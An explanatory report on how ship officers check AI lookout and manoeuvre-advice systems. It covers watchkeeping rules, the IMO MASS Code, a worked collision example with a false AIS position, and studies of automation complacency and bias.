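# Human verification of AI navigation advice at sea and the evidence on automation complacency among bridge officers

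## The bridge watch, automated advice and the meaning of complacency

Human verification of AI navigation advice means that a ship's officer checks what an automated system reports or recommends before relying on it. This now matters in practice because some bridges carry software that older ships lacked. An AI lookout system uses cameras and machine learning to detect, classify and rank nearby vessels and objects. A manoeuvre advice system recommends changing course or speed, or keeping both, and leaves the decision to the officer. Either kind of system can be wrong, and the usual safeguard is the officer, who is expected, under rules and company procedures, to check the output.

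Human verification is a safeguard only if officers actually check the advice. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because the system has been reliable. Researchers disagree about its causes and how much the term explains, but the practical question is whether the officer notices wrong advice in time. That depends partly on who is on the bridge, what the instruments already do, and how much of the decision the system takes over.

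### Who keeps the watch, and with what

Ships' officers take turns keeping watch day and night, commonly for four hours at a time. The STCW Convention, the international agreement on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers, sets out how the master and the officer of the watch divide their duties. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), an information document from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), reprints the relevant chapter. The master commands the ship and must ensure that the watch arrangements are adequate. The officer of the watch is the master's representative and has primary responsibility "at all times" for safe navigation and for obeying the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The officer keeps this responsibility even when the master is on the bridge, until the master expressly takes it over and both understand that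 this has happened.

The lookout watches and listens, and must have no other duties that would interfere. The person steering does not count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel. *STCW Table A-II/4* lists competences for crew who do this work, including reporting the approximate bearing, or direction from the ship, of a light, sound signal or object. In daylight the officer may be the sole lookout if they have considered the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and if help can come to the bridge at once. On a clear afternoon in open water, one person may be navigating, keeping lookout and checking the software.

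That person has several instruments. Radar sends out radio pulses and displays their echoes. Radar plotting follows each echo over some minutes and calculates the other ship's course, speed and closest point of approach, which is how close the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. Many radars also offer a "trial manoeuvre", which shows how turning one's own ship or changing its speed would alter the passing distances. Radar needs no cooperation from the other ship, but AMSA's text warns that small or poor echoes may escape detection.

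AIS depends on cooperation between ships. Each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio, and nearby receivers plot the reports on the radar screen or the chart. This gives the officer a name and a heading for what would otherwise be an unidentified echo. But the data come from the other ship's own equipment, so if that ship sends a false position, every bridge that receives it will display the false position.

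ECDIS, the electronic chart system, shows the ship's position and planned route and warns of dangers such as shallow water ahead, based on safety limits the officer has entered. The autopilot holds a heading or, when connected to the chart system, follows the planned route. A conventional autopilot does not respond to other ships. The STCW text calls it "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop under automatic steering to the point where an officer without assistance has to interrupt the lookout to take emergency action.

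The watch alarm guards against an officer falling asleep or leaving the bridge. The officer must press a button or show some other activity at set intervals. Otherwise, an alarm sounds on the bridge and then, if there is still no response, where the master or another officer will hear it. The system tests only whether the officer is present and awake, so it does not detect an officer who resets it on time but never looks out of the window.

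### How much of the decision the system takes

Researchers have long graded automation by what it leaves people to do. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, trace the practice to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose ten levels run from manual work to full computer control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses four degrees: a ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees classify whole ships, largely by where the people are. A crewed ship with a manoeuvre advice system and a crewed ship with only an autopilot can both fall under the first degree, so the scheme is too coarse for studying how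 officers check automated advice.

A finer scale covers only the task of keeping clear of other ships, and classifies systems by what they do and what happens if the officer does nothing.

| What the system does | What is left to the officer | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shows data | Finding the danger, judging it, choosing and making the manoeuvre | The ship keeps its course and speed |
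| Ranks risks | Judging whether the ranking is right, then choosing and acting | The ship keeps its course and speed |
| Recommends a manoeuvre | Accepting, changing or rejecting the advice, then acting | The ship keeps its course and speed |
| Executes after approval | Approving or refusing | The ship keeps its course and speed |
| Executes unless vetoed | Watching, and stopping a bad manoeuvre in time | The ship manoeuvres |
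| Acts alone | Nothing, as far as this encounter goes | The ship manoeuvres |

The order roughly follows the stages of a control action in IMO's non-mandatory 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and implementing the decision.

In their basic use, radar, AIS and ECDIS show data. Radar plotting also partly ranks ships by sounding an alarm for any whose predicted passing distance falls below a limit, and AI lookout systems extend this to objects that their cameras detect. Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä, recommends manoeuvres by drawing suggested changes of course or speed on a screen and updating them as the traffic moves. The officer's settings for passing distance and warning time determine when a suggestion appears, and the calculation assumes that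 other ships will hold their course and speed.

Execution after approval, in which the system acts once the officer agrees, is harder to illustrate for collision avoidance. The closest familiar comparison is route-keeping, where the officer checks a planned route and the autopilot then steers it, but the officer approves that route well in advance and without considering traffic.

Trials in Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation runs, have gone further. Five consortia tested autonomous navigation from berth to berth on commercial routes, using a tourist boat, coastal container ships and large ferries. *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), by ClassNK, the Japanese body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, reports that the ships automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats, while seafarers on board supervised. This comes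 closest to an arrangement in which the system acts unless a person vetoes it. The result is evidence that the machinery worked, but it does not show how closely the supervisors were watching or whether they would have caught a bad manoeuvre. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* reports that only a limited number of ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, though successful trials are increasing. Zhang and colleagues note that staff ashore still monitor and support even ships with the highest degree of autonomy.

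The last column of the table distinguishes between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop", phrases that writers on automation often use loosely. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself under the supervision of a person who can override it. If the officer is not paying attention, the manoeuvre does not happen in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second. IMO's code defines "override" as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation, but it does not define either phrase.

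Some forms of supervision are stronger than others. For remote operation from shore, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who evaluates the incoming information and decides whether to take over, from an operator who stands by until the system requests help. The second arrangement offers little protection against a fault the system has not detected, because the system will not send a request.

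Having an officer in the loop also offers less protection than it seems to when the system recommends no action. The ship holds its course whether the officer approves that recommendation or has not read the screen.

### A ship crossing from starboard

An encounter with invented but ordinary figures shows how the terms differ. An officer's ship is heading due north at 12 knots in clear weather. Another ship, four nautical miles ahead and four to starboard, is heading due west at the same speed. Both will reach the same spot in 20 minutes. From the bridge, the other ship is 5.7 nautical miles away on a compass bearing of 045 degrees, and the bearing will stay the same as it approaches. A steady bearing with a shrinking distance is the classic sign of a collision course. Under the STCW text in AMSA's document, officers are to take frequent compass bearings of approaching ships for this reason.

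*COLREG Rules*, an online digest, summarises Rule 15 as requiring the ship that has the other on her starboard side to keep out of the way, and Rule 16 as requiring her to do so by early and substantial action. The part of Rule 17 quoted in IMO's *COLREG* allows the other ship, the "stand-on" vessel, to manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the first ship is not taking appropriate action. The stand-on vessel's officers may therefore still be able to prevent a collision, but they would be acting late.

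Now suppose that the other ship's AIS reports its course and speed correctly and its position wrongly, 1.5 miles too far east. A manoeuvre advice system that works from AIS takes the relative position **r** and the relative velocity **v** of the two ships and finds the time of closest approach:

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The closest point of approach is then the length of **r** + **v**t. With the true position, this distance is zero miles after 20 minutes. With the false position, it is 1.1 miles after about 24 minutes, and the other ship passes astern. If the officer has set half a mile as the smallest acceptable distance, the system does the arithmetic correctly but, using the false position, finds nothing to avoid and recommends holding course.

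An officer can easily find the error by checking the AIS data against either the compass or the radar, which takes about a minute. According to AIS, the ship should bear 054 degrees, then 057 six minutes later, but the compass bearing is 045 both times. The radar shows the ship's echo at 5.7 miles, while its AIS symbol is at 6.8 miles.

*Trust* is the officer's attitude towards the system, meaning how far they expect it to be right and to serve their purpose. *Reliance* is what they do with its output. The two often go together, but an officer who distrusts the system may still follow it because a radio call left no time to take a bearing. An officer who trusts it may take the bearing anyway, out of habit or because the master's standing orders require it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore an uncertain guide to what officers do on watch.

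*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. Our officer is complacent if they glance at the screen, see a passing distance of over a mile, and look no further because the system has been right on every previous watch. How much checking is warranted is a matter of judgement. Here the judgement is easy, because a check takes a minute, the officer has 20 minutes, and an error could lead to a collision. It would be much harder with 15 ships on the screen and one officer on the bridge, and an officer who left some ships unchecked might be dividing their attention sensibly.

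*Automation bias* means letting a system's output replace one's own search for information and weighing of it. It overlaps with complacency, and an officer can show both. The two differ most clearly when an officer checks the system's advice but gives the result no weight. For example, an officer might take two bearings, find both at 045, and decide that they must have misread the compass because the system predicts a safe pass. This officer would still comply with a procedure that only requires taking the bearing.

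The resulting errors take two forms. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, the display might mark a crossing ship as low risk and sound no alarm, so the officer, busy with paperwork, never considers it. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. An officer who has seen the ship, suspects a steady bearing and is about to turn to starboard might read "hold course" and abandon the turn, even though it was the right decision. In both cases the officer's ship continues north at 12 knots towards the same collision, so an investigator could not identify the error from the ship's track alone and would need to know what the officer saw and intended.

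Accepting advice is often right. Suppose the circumstances are the same except that the AIS position is correct. The officer compares the radar echo with the AIS symbol and finds that they coincide, takes a bearing of 054 and then one of 057, sees that the other ship will pass well astern, and holds course. This is a *justified acceptance*. An officer who held course in the same circumstances without looking would have been complacent, even though the ships would still have passed safely. A good check doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the AIS position could become wrong just after the comparison. Complacency depends on how the officer checked, so years of safe passages can occur with a great deal of complacency or very little.

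### Two meanings of verification

Engineers and seafarers use "verification" for different activities. IMO's code defines it in the engineers' sense, as testing and evaluation to prove that a ship's systems "meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of their development". This happens before approval, or again after a major modification. Elsewhere the code uses "verify" for something crews do. People responsible for operating the ship should be able to "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate", and the software should let them verify the accuracy of its output at any time during operations.

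The system in the crossing example could have passed the first kind of testing even if the tests were sound, because the software did what its designers intended with the position it received. Designers might add an automatic comparison between radar and AIS, which would catch this error but not others. The officer has to catch the rest by judging one output about one ship in the few minutes when it matters. Below, "verification" means that judgement, and a *verification step* is a prescribed action, such as taking a compass bearing or matching an AIS symbol to its radar echo, that the officer uses to check a system's output before relying on it.

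## What the rules require officers to verify

An officer using a manoeuvre advice system works under two sets of rules. IMO's MASS Code, in effect since 1 July 2026, expressly mentions verifying a system's decisions, but it is voluntary and covers few ships. The older rules on collisions, watchkeeping and safety management are binding on nearly all merchant ships. They require officers to judge traffic by several means but contain little about advice from software. Neither set specifies how to check a particular recommendation, so it is largely up to the shipping company to decide how.

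### Which ships the MASS Code covers

The MASS Code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and have systems that enable autonomous or remote operation. It excludes passenger ships, cargo high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It applies to an eligible ship only when the flag administration (the maritime authority of the country whose flag the ship flies) considers other instruments insufficient or impracticable to comply with. IMO's safety committee also invited governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

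According to the preamble, a MASS differs from other ships in having autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing functions" that the crew on board would otherwise perform. More automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. A ship whose officer reads advice and then gives every helm order would seem not to qualify.

The definitions make this less certain. Equipment counts as autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. Acquiring or analysing information can count as a control action, so on a literal reading, an AI lookout system that finds and classifies other ships without the officer's help performs an autonomous function. The code also allows for ships with just one autonomous function. Chapter 16 divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and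 grounding avoidance, and route execution, any of which may be autonomous while people on board do the rest. One flag administration could therefore apply the code to a camera lookout while another treats the same cameras as an aid to an ordinary lookout.

The provisions use "should" throughout and gain force when a flag administration makes them conditions of approval. A ship that passes the survey receives a MASS Safety Certificate, with a record summarising how tasks are split between people and software. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, expects that such approvals may shape what authorities and the industry consider reasonable before any binding code exists.

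### What supervisors should be able to do

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the main provision on human checking in IMO's code, crew and remote operators who manage a MASS should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", supervise it, and intervene or override it if required. The provision covers only the ability to do these things, so a ship could comply even if its officer never checked a decision, provided the officer had the instruments, training and time to do so.

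The words "as appropriate" leave open which decisions need checking, whether the officer must check before the ship acts, and what to check against. For the crossing ship that broadcasts a false AIS position, the officer might compare its AIS symbol with its radar echo, read the system's explanation of its choice, or press a button marked "accept". Only the comparison could reveal the error, because the explanation would rest on the same false position. The paragraph does not rule out the other two responses. It is also unclear whether "hold course" counts as a system-initiated decision, since the ship continues as before.

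Some looseness is sensible, because everyone would soon break a rule that required a full check of every ship in heavy traffic. The code is stricter about voyage plans. An autonomous navigation system should be unable to use a plan it receives, or any modification to it, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. Chapter 16 has no matching requirement for collision avoidance. Under that chapter, decisions to change course or speed should be timely, stay within safe operating limits, rest on an assessment of the risk, and not create another intolerable danger. The difference is probably due to time, since a master can study a plan before departure but traffic may leave only minutes to decide.

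Under paragraph 8.7.2, the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. Under 8.7.4, they should have ample time and sufficient information to establish situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The code does not specify how long "ample" is. If the system in the crossing example hands over to the officer five minutes before the collision, the ships are 1.4 nautical miles apart and closing at 17 knots. The officer no longer has time to take two bearings six minutes apart, and must still choose a manoeuvre and turn the ship.

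The system also will not hand over if it has not detected the fault, as with the false AIS position, so the duty to be prepared to take over does not replace the check.

Under paragraph 10.7, the software should let crew verify its output and performance "by providing timely indicators of task status". In the crossing example, all of these indicators could read normal because the receiver, the calculation and the display are working. The officer needs to know that the other ship's position came from AIS alone and that the radar shows the ship somewhere else. The code's transparency provisions might support a demand for this information, but they mainly concern whether relevant personnel understand the technology, its data sources and its methods. They do not address a quick comparison during a watch.

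Alerts are similarly limited to faults that the system can detect. The system should warn the crew when a critical component is operating, or is about to operate, outside the conditions it was designed for. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do.

Paragraph 16.5 sets a stricter standard for overrides. The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple, let a person take control immediately, and be independent of that system. Paragraphs 8.7 and 10.7 do not set the same standard of independence for the information an officer uses to decide whether to override. An officer could therefore have a separate, reliable override control but see no reason to use it when it is needed.

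### What the log and the company procedures add

Paragraph 9.10 calls for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including any automated decision-making. The ship or its operator should keep the data for at least 30 days and make them available to the flag administration and accident investigators on request. The ordinary SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, which store bridge audio and instrument data, also apply.

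Such logs will probably record what the software did during an encounter better than what the officer did. A button press leaves a timed entry, but an officer who takes a compass bearing may leave no record unless a microphone picks up a remark or the officer writes the bearing down. A company that wants proof of checking therefore has a reason to prefer button presses, even where a bearing would be the better check.

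Paragraph 11.2 leaves the details of supervision to the company's safety management system, its documented procedures for running its ships. These procedures should cover every foreseeable mode of operation and account for what the autonomous functions can and cannot do, how people interact with them, and the stresses on those people. They should also preserve the master's overriding authority. The company should have internal processes to verify that the procedures are effective. This means that a company that tells officers to verify navigation advice should also have some way of finding out whether they do so and whether they catch errors.

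The code comes closest to addressing complacency in paragraph 14.3, under which companies should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but it gives no method. An earlier draft listed competences for remote operators, including managing the risks of automated systems, "especially, the dangers of over-reliance on automated systems". The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) reproduces that draft alongside changes that Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, the Netherlands and several seafaring organisations proposed. Their proposal replaced the list with general requirements for training and competence.

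The sponsors wanted the voluntary code to set only high-level requirements, in wording close to STCW, and suggested that generic training requirements could emerge from experience with the code. They did not argue that over-reliance was unimportant. The adopted training provisions follow that approach. Crew on board should receive additional training in the ship's technologies, and remote operators should demonstrate that they can perform their functions, but the provisions no longer include the warning about over-reliance. Training providers can still teach it, although auditors will find only general wording in the code's training paragraphs.

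### Functions that need nobody, and people who must be ready

Under the code, an autonomous function determines what to do without human intervention, yet people should be able to verify its decisions and always be ready to take over. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, calls this an apparent contradiction and questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the code. She worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text still contains both the definition and the duty. Paragraph 8.7.2 includes an acknowledgement that operation without any human interaction "has limitations", but no explanation of how the two fit together.

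The two can be reconciled in principle. "Without human intervention" describes what the system can do under specified conditions, and a person can still supervise it when no intervention is needed, as an officer does with an autopilot. Supervision remains difficult in practice because the better the function works within its limits, the less the supervisor has to do, yet that person is still expected under the code to be ready at any time.

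Leite Neves da Luz focuses more on what the supervisor can actually do than on the definition. He argues that human oversight requires a person who can evaluate the output, understand its limits and act against it, not someone who "merely receives or confirms a system output". In his view, this requires intelligible information, enough time, clear lines of authority, and records that show afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible. Where these are missing, he sees a "capability gap", in which a person has the responsibility but not the means to carry it out.

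This is a persuasive account of what paragraph 8.7 would have to mean to protect anyone, but it goes further than the paragraph's wording. He presents it as a functional reading of the code, not as a new legal test. A flag administration that counted pressing an "accept" button as verification would be reading "as appropriate" loosely, but it is hard to find a sentence that forbids this.

### The trial phase and the binding code

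IMO plans to monitor real-world use of the voluntary code during an "experience-building phase" and use what it learns to inform the mandatory version, according to the *Brief* from ABS, the American ship classification society. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the Maritime Safety Committee developed a draft framework for this phase at its May 2026 session. The committee plans to continue the work at its 112th session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*), so it has not yet decided what the phase will measure.

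IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) schedules work on the mandatory code for 2028, together with a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force. IMO expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. These dates have slipped from the original targets of 2025 for the voluntary code and 2028 for the mandatory one, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from IACS, the international association of classification societies.

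Leite Neves da Luz argues that the phase should not only count voyages without casualties but also test attempted overrides under time pressure, competing alerts from several ships and poor communication links. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine operation. The same reasoning applies to officers' checks, because a voyage on which the system gave no wrong advice cannot show whether the officer would have caught any.

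### What governs advice on a conventional bridge

Officers who use AI advice systems will work mainly under older rules, starting with the COLREGs, until 2032 at the earliest, and after that on ships outside the code. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances. The purpose is to let the officer assess fully what is happening around the ship and whether a collision could follow. An AI lookout system can be one of the available means, but it cannot replace sight and hearing.

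Rule 7 requires officers to use all available means appropriate to the circumstances to determine whether there is a risk of collision. They must treat the risk as real if there is any doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. They must not make assumptions based on "scanty information", especially scanty radar information.

The compass bearing of the crossing ship stays at 045 degrees, so the officer must treat the two ships as being at risk of collision, whatever passing distance the software shows. Rule 15 then requires the officer to keep out of the other ship's way. An officer who took both bearings and still followed the software's advice to hold course would be breaking the rules. The advice would not excuse the officer, because under Rule 2 nothing in the COLREGs excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting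 them.

The rule is strong for an officer who has taken the bearings but weaker as an instruction to take them, because "appropriate to the circumstances" leaves the officer to decide how many ships to check, how often and by what means. Nobody on the bridge has to approve that judgement, though a court or an investigator may disagree with it later.

The STCW watchkeeping chapter is more specific about machines. It requires the officer to take frequent bearings of approaching ships, check the ship's own course, position and speed at sufficiently frequent intervals, and test the autopilot manually at least once a watch. In coastal and congested waters, officers should fix the ship's position by more than one method whenever circumstances allow. Each of these provisions specifies an action and the equipment or information it applies to, but the chapter has no equivalent for manoeuvre advice.

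STCW also covers over-reliance in its training guidance. The guidance on automatic radar plotting warns that the limitations of the equipment and its sensors make over-reliance dangerous, particularly for keeping a lookout. The warning fits systems that advise on manoeuvres, since they may use the same radar tracks, but it was written for plotting aids and predates AI advice, so instructors have to make the connection themselves.

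IMO's guidance on good practice with ECDIS also notes that some units have failed to display charted features or sound alarms correctly, and it stresses training and up-to-date software. An officer who has run the automatic route check still has to look along the route. New equipment standards will not remove that need. PortNews' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* (2026) reports that revised performance standards will apply to every ECDIS installed from 1 January 2029, and that an IMO sub-committee has finalised draft guidance on exchanging routes digitally between ship and shore. Officers will have to check routes sent from shore too.

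Technology may reduce some errors at their source. The committee that adopted the MASS Code also approved a more advanced radio system as an alternative to AIS, and IMO expects the new regulations to enter into force on 1 January 2028. The system authenticates messages, which should make it harder for an impostor to broadcast false ship positions. It would not help if the crossing ship's own satellite receiver were faulty, because the message would be genuine and the position would still be 1.5 miles out.

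### Turning a general duty into a procedure

The ISM Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory for most large merchant ships, makes companies responsible for filling these gaps. A company must assess the identified risks to its ships and establish safeguards and procedures for key operations on board. It must also define the master's responsibility for verifying that the crew observe its requirements, and audit its own safety management system. A company that installs a manoeuvre advice system should therefore consider how the advice could be wrong and what the officer will do about it. The Code does not specify these checks, so two ships with the same software may have quite different ones, or one may have none beyond the general watchkeeping rules.

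Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, add design requirements. The Norwegian society DNV grades automated navigation functions in its guideline DNV-CG-0264. At one grade, the system may carry out its decision only after a person acknowledges it. But an officer can acknowledge a manoeuvre in a second without looking at the radar, and the system will proceed as it would after careful verification.

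The societies' joint work has so far concentrated on other questions. IACS is preparing recommendations on risk assessment for complex systems and on communications with ships, and is considering others on remote operations centres and on documents that describe how a ship will operate. It regards the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships, because without them nobody can properly define how to verify and validate the equipment. Verification here means engineers checking the equipment, and it would not establish which bearing an officer should take.

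Suppose a company procedure requires officers to check any ship that the advice system predicts will pass within one mile, by comparing its AIS symbol with its radar echo and taking two compass bearings six minutes apart. This instruction is clear, quick to follow and easy to audit, but it would not have required the officer to check the crossing ship, because the false position gave a predicted passing distance of 1.1 miles.

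The procedure is flawed because it uses the system's own output to decide when the officer must verify it. A better trigger would come from another source. For example, the officer could check every ship that the radar shows within six miles and that could cross their own ship's track. That would include the crossing ship, whose echo was at 5.7 miles. The officer would have more checking to do, and might not manage it alone in a busy strait. The company would then have to choose between using a less strict trigger, adding a second person on the bridge and slowing the ship. The procedure should also specify what happens when the sources disagree. Rule 7 requires the officer to assume a risk of collision, and a company could also require the officer to call the master and stop using the advice for that ship.

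### Whether the EU AI Act fills the gap

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law from outside shipping, explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes enabling those people to remain aware of this bias. Neither the COLREGs nor the adopted MASS Code is as explicit.

However, Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply directly to products covered by the EU's marine equipment directive. Instead, the Act amends the directive so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for equipment with AI safety components. Any duty under those standards would fall on the manufacturer and would not give the officer of the watch a new rule to follow.

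The directive covers equipment, such as radar and ECDIS, that needs a flag state's approval under international conventions. A separate manoeuvre advice system that no convention requires may not fall under the directive, and in that case it is doubtful whether the system would count as high-risk under the Act. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a manufacturer or shipowner relying on this point would need to check the current consolidated text.

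### Why the rules want someone to check

The most obvious purpose of verification is to catch errors. Under IMO's code, designers should reduce risk mainly through independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not defeat them all. An officer's check can be one of these layers if it uses information the system did not use, such as a compass bearing. Rereading the system's display is not an independent check, because the officer is looking at the same data again.

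Checking also keeps the officer aware of the traffic, even when the system is right. The provisions on situational awareness and attentiveness are based on the assumption that someone who may have to take over needs to know beforehand what is happening. An officer who has checked 50 correct recommendations has looked at 50 ships and is better prepared for the next one.

Preserving skill is a less explicit reason, though the code suggests it when it calls for the crew and remote operators to hold joint drills on system failures. In the paper that the Council of the EU circulated, the sponsors wanted everyone in the required crew to be competent in every mode of operation, "so that they are able to intervene, as required". Training can give officers that competence initially, and regularly taking bearings and plotting positions would help them keep it.

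A check also establishes who is responsible. The MASS Code makes one master responsible for the ship at any given time and requires clear lines of authority between the crew on board and operators ashore. The sponsors said this would prevent confusion over who had authority. They also proposed that a remote operator should not validate the safety of a task that the flag administration requires someone to do on board, such as work or rescue in an enclosed space. The adopted code keeps the substance of this proposal by barring remote operators from such tasks. The principle that the person who approves something should be able to see whether it is safe is also useful for advice systems.

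Finally, a check can leave a record, such as a note of the bearings or a log of what the officer opened on the screen. This would help an investigator tell an omission error from a commission error and determine whether there had been time to intervene.

These reasons do not all favour the same step.

| Step in the crossing encounter | What it does well | What it does poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Officer presses "accept" | Records who approved the advice and when | Reveals nothing about the false position |
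| Officer compares the radar echo with the AIS symbol | Catches the false position and directs attention to the ship | Leaves little record unless the equipment logs it |
| Officer takes two compass bearings | Catches the risk, exercises a basic skill and requires a look outside | Takes several minutes and may leave no record |
| Software compares radar with AIS automatically | Catches the false position without relying on the officer's attention | Gives the officer no practice and little reason to look outside |

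A company that mainly wants to avoid collisions would require officers to compare the AI's advice with radar or the compass. If it mainly wants evidence for an insurer or a court, it may choose to have them press a button to confirm that they checked the advice. It can require both, but this adds work during the watch. If it requires only the button, its records may show perfect compliance even when no officer has made the comparison.

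## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Psychologists have found that people check a machine less when it is usually right and they have other work to do. An officer who presses "accept" without looking at the radar is therefore not necessarily lazy or badly trained. Most of the experiments used simplified flying tasks or simulated process control, such as running a power plant, and most of the participants were students. They can explain why officers might stop checking, but they don't measure how often officers do.

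### How the habit forms

In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Their account might apply to a bridge officer who is new to a manoeuvre advice system. The officer compares each recommendation with the radar, and the recommendations turn out to be right. The officer also has to answer the radio, fix the ship's position and finish the paperwork. Neglecting any of these tasks soon causes trouble, but skipping a radar comparison usually has no visible effect. The officer's attention shifts to the other tasks, perhaps without any decision to check less.

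The habit then lasts because nothing corrects it. Suppose the system is wrong about one ship in 1,000 and the officer deals with 20 ships a day. After 50 days, there is still a 37% chance that it has never been wrong. Even when it has been wrong, an officer who has stopped checking notices only the errors that cause a scare. If a ship's AIS position is wrong but the ship passes at a safe distance, the officer counts another success. By the time an error matters, the officer is checking too little to catch it. People check more after they notice a failure, which is why some researchers deliberately expose trainees to failures.

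Parasuraman and Manzey's account also covers people who look at the right display but do not take in what it shows. In the crossing encounter, an officer who expects the radar echo and the AIS symbol to match might look at both and not notice the gap between them. An eye tracker would record this as a check, and the officer might sincerely remember it as one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

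### What constant reliability does

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that this kind of complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at detecting the system's failures.

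When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They were evidently able to monitor the system, so the competing tasks must have been part of the problem. This supports the attention account well, but the experiment compared constant reliability with varying reliability rather than good automation with bad. It also measured only what people detected, so we can't tell whether they missed a failure because they did not look or because they looked without taking it in.

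### Errors people make only with an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same work without one. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had an aid that told them when to respond and what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

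| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, the students who had it got fewer than six right, while the others got nearly all of them right. A company that compared only the total scores would miss this and install the aid. If every event mattered equally and people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would be worth having until it was wrong about one time in five. But at sea, failing to notice one impending collision can matter more than making many routine decisions slightly better.

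On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they were not relying on it out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. But those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Telling officers that a system can be wrong may therefore do little if they still regard watching the traffic as the system's job.

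One result fits the attention account poorly. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other work, they should have tracked the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better and they found the work just as hard. The tracking score may have varied too much to reveal a small gain. Or people may search less when they expect an alert, whether or not they use the spare attention.

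### A second person, and an order to verify

Skitka next tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same finding in a journal article, but apparently from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

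People may make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as they did alone. The pairs in Skitka's own study were students with no crew training, and both members watched the same screen. In a parallel NASA study, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as the students, but there were no pilots working alone for comparison. It would be unwise to count a second person at the same screen as a safeguard, but these studies provide little evidence about a ship's lookout, who watches the sea and so has information that the display may lack.

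In the same experiment, Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. A third group also had to verify them, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Displaying "Verify" with each instruction had no detectable effect, and none of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

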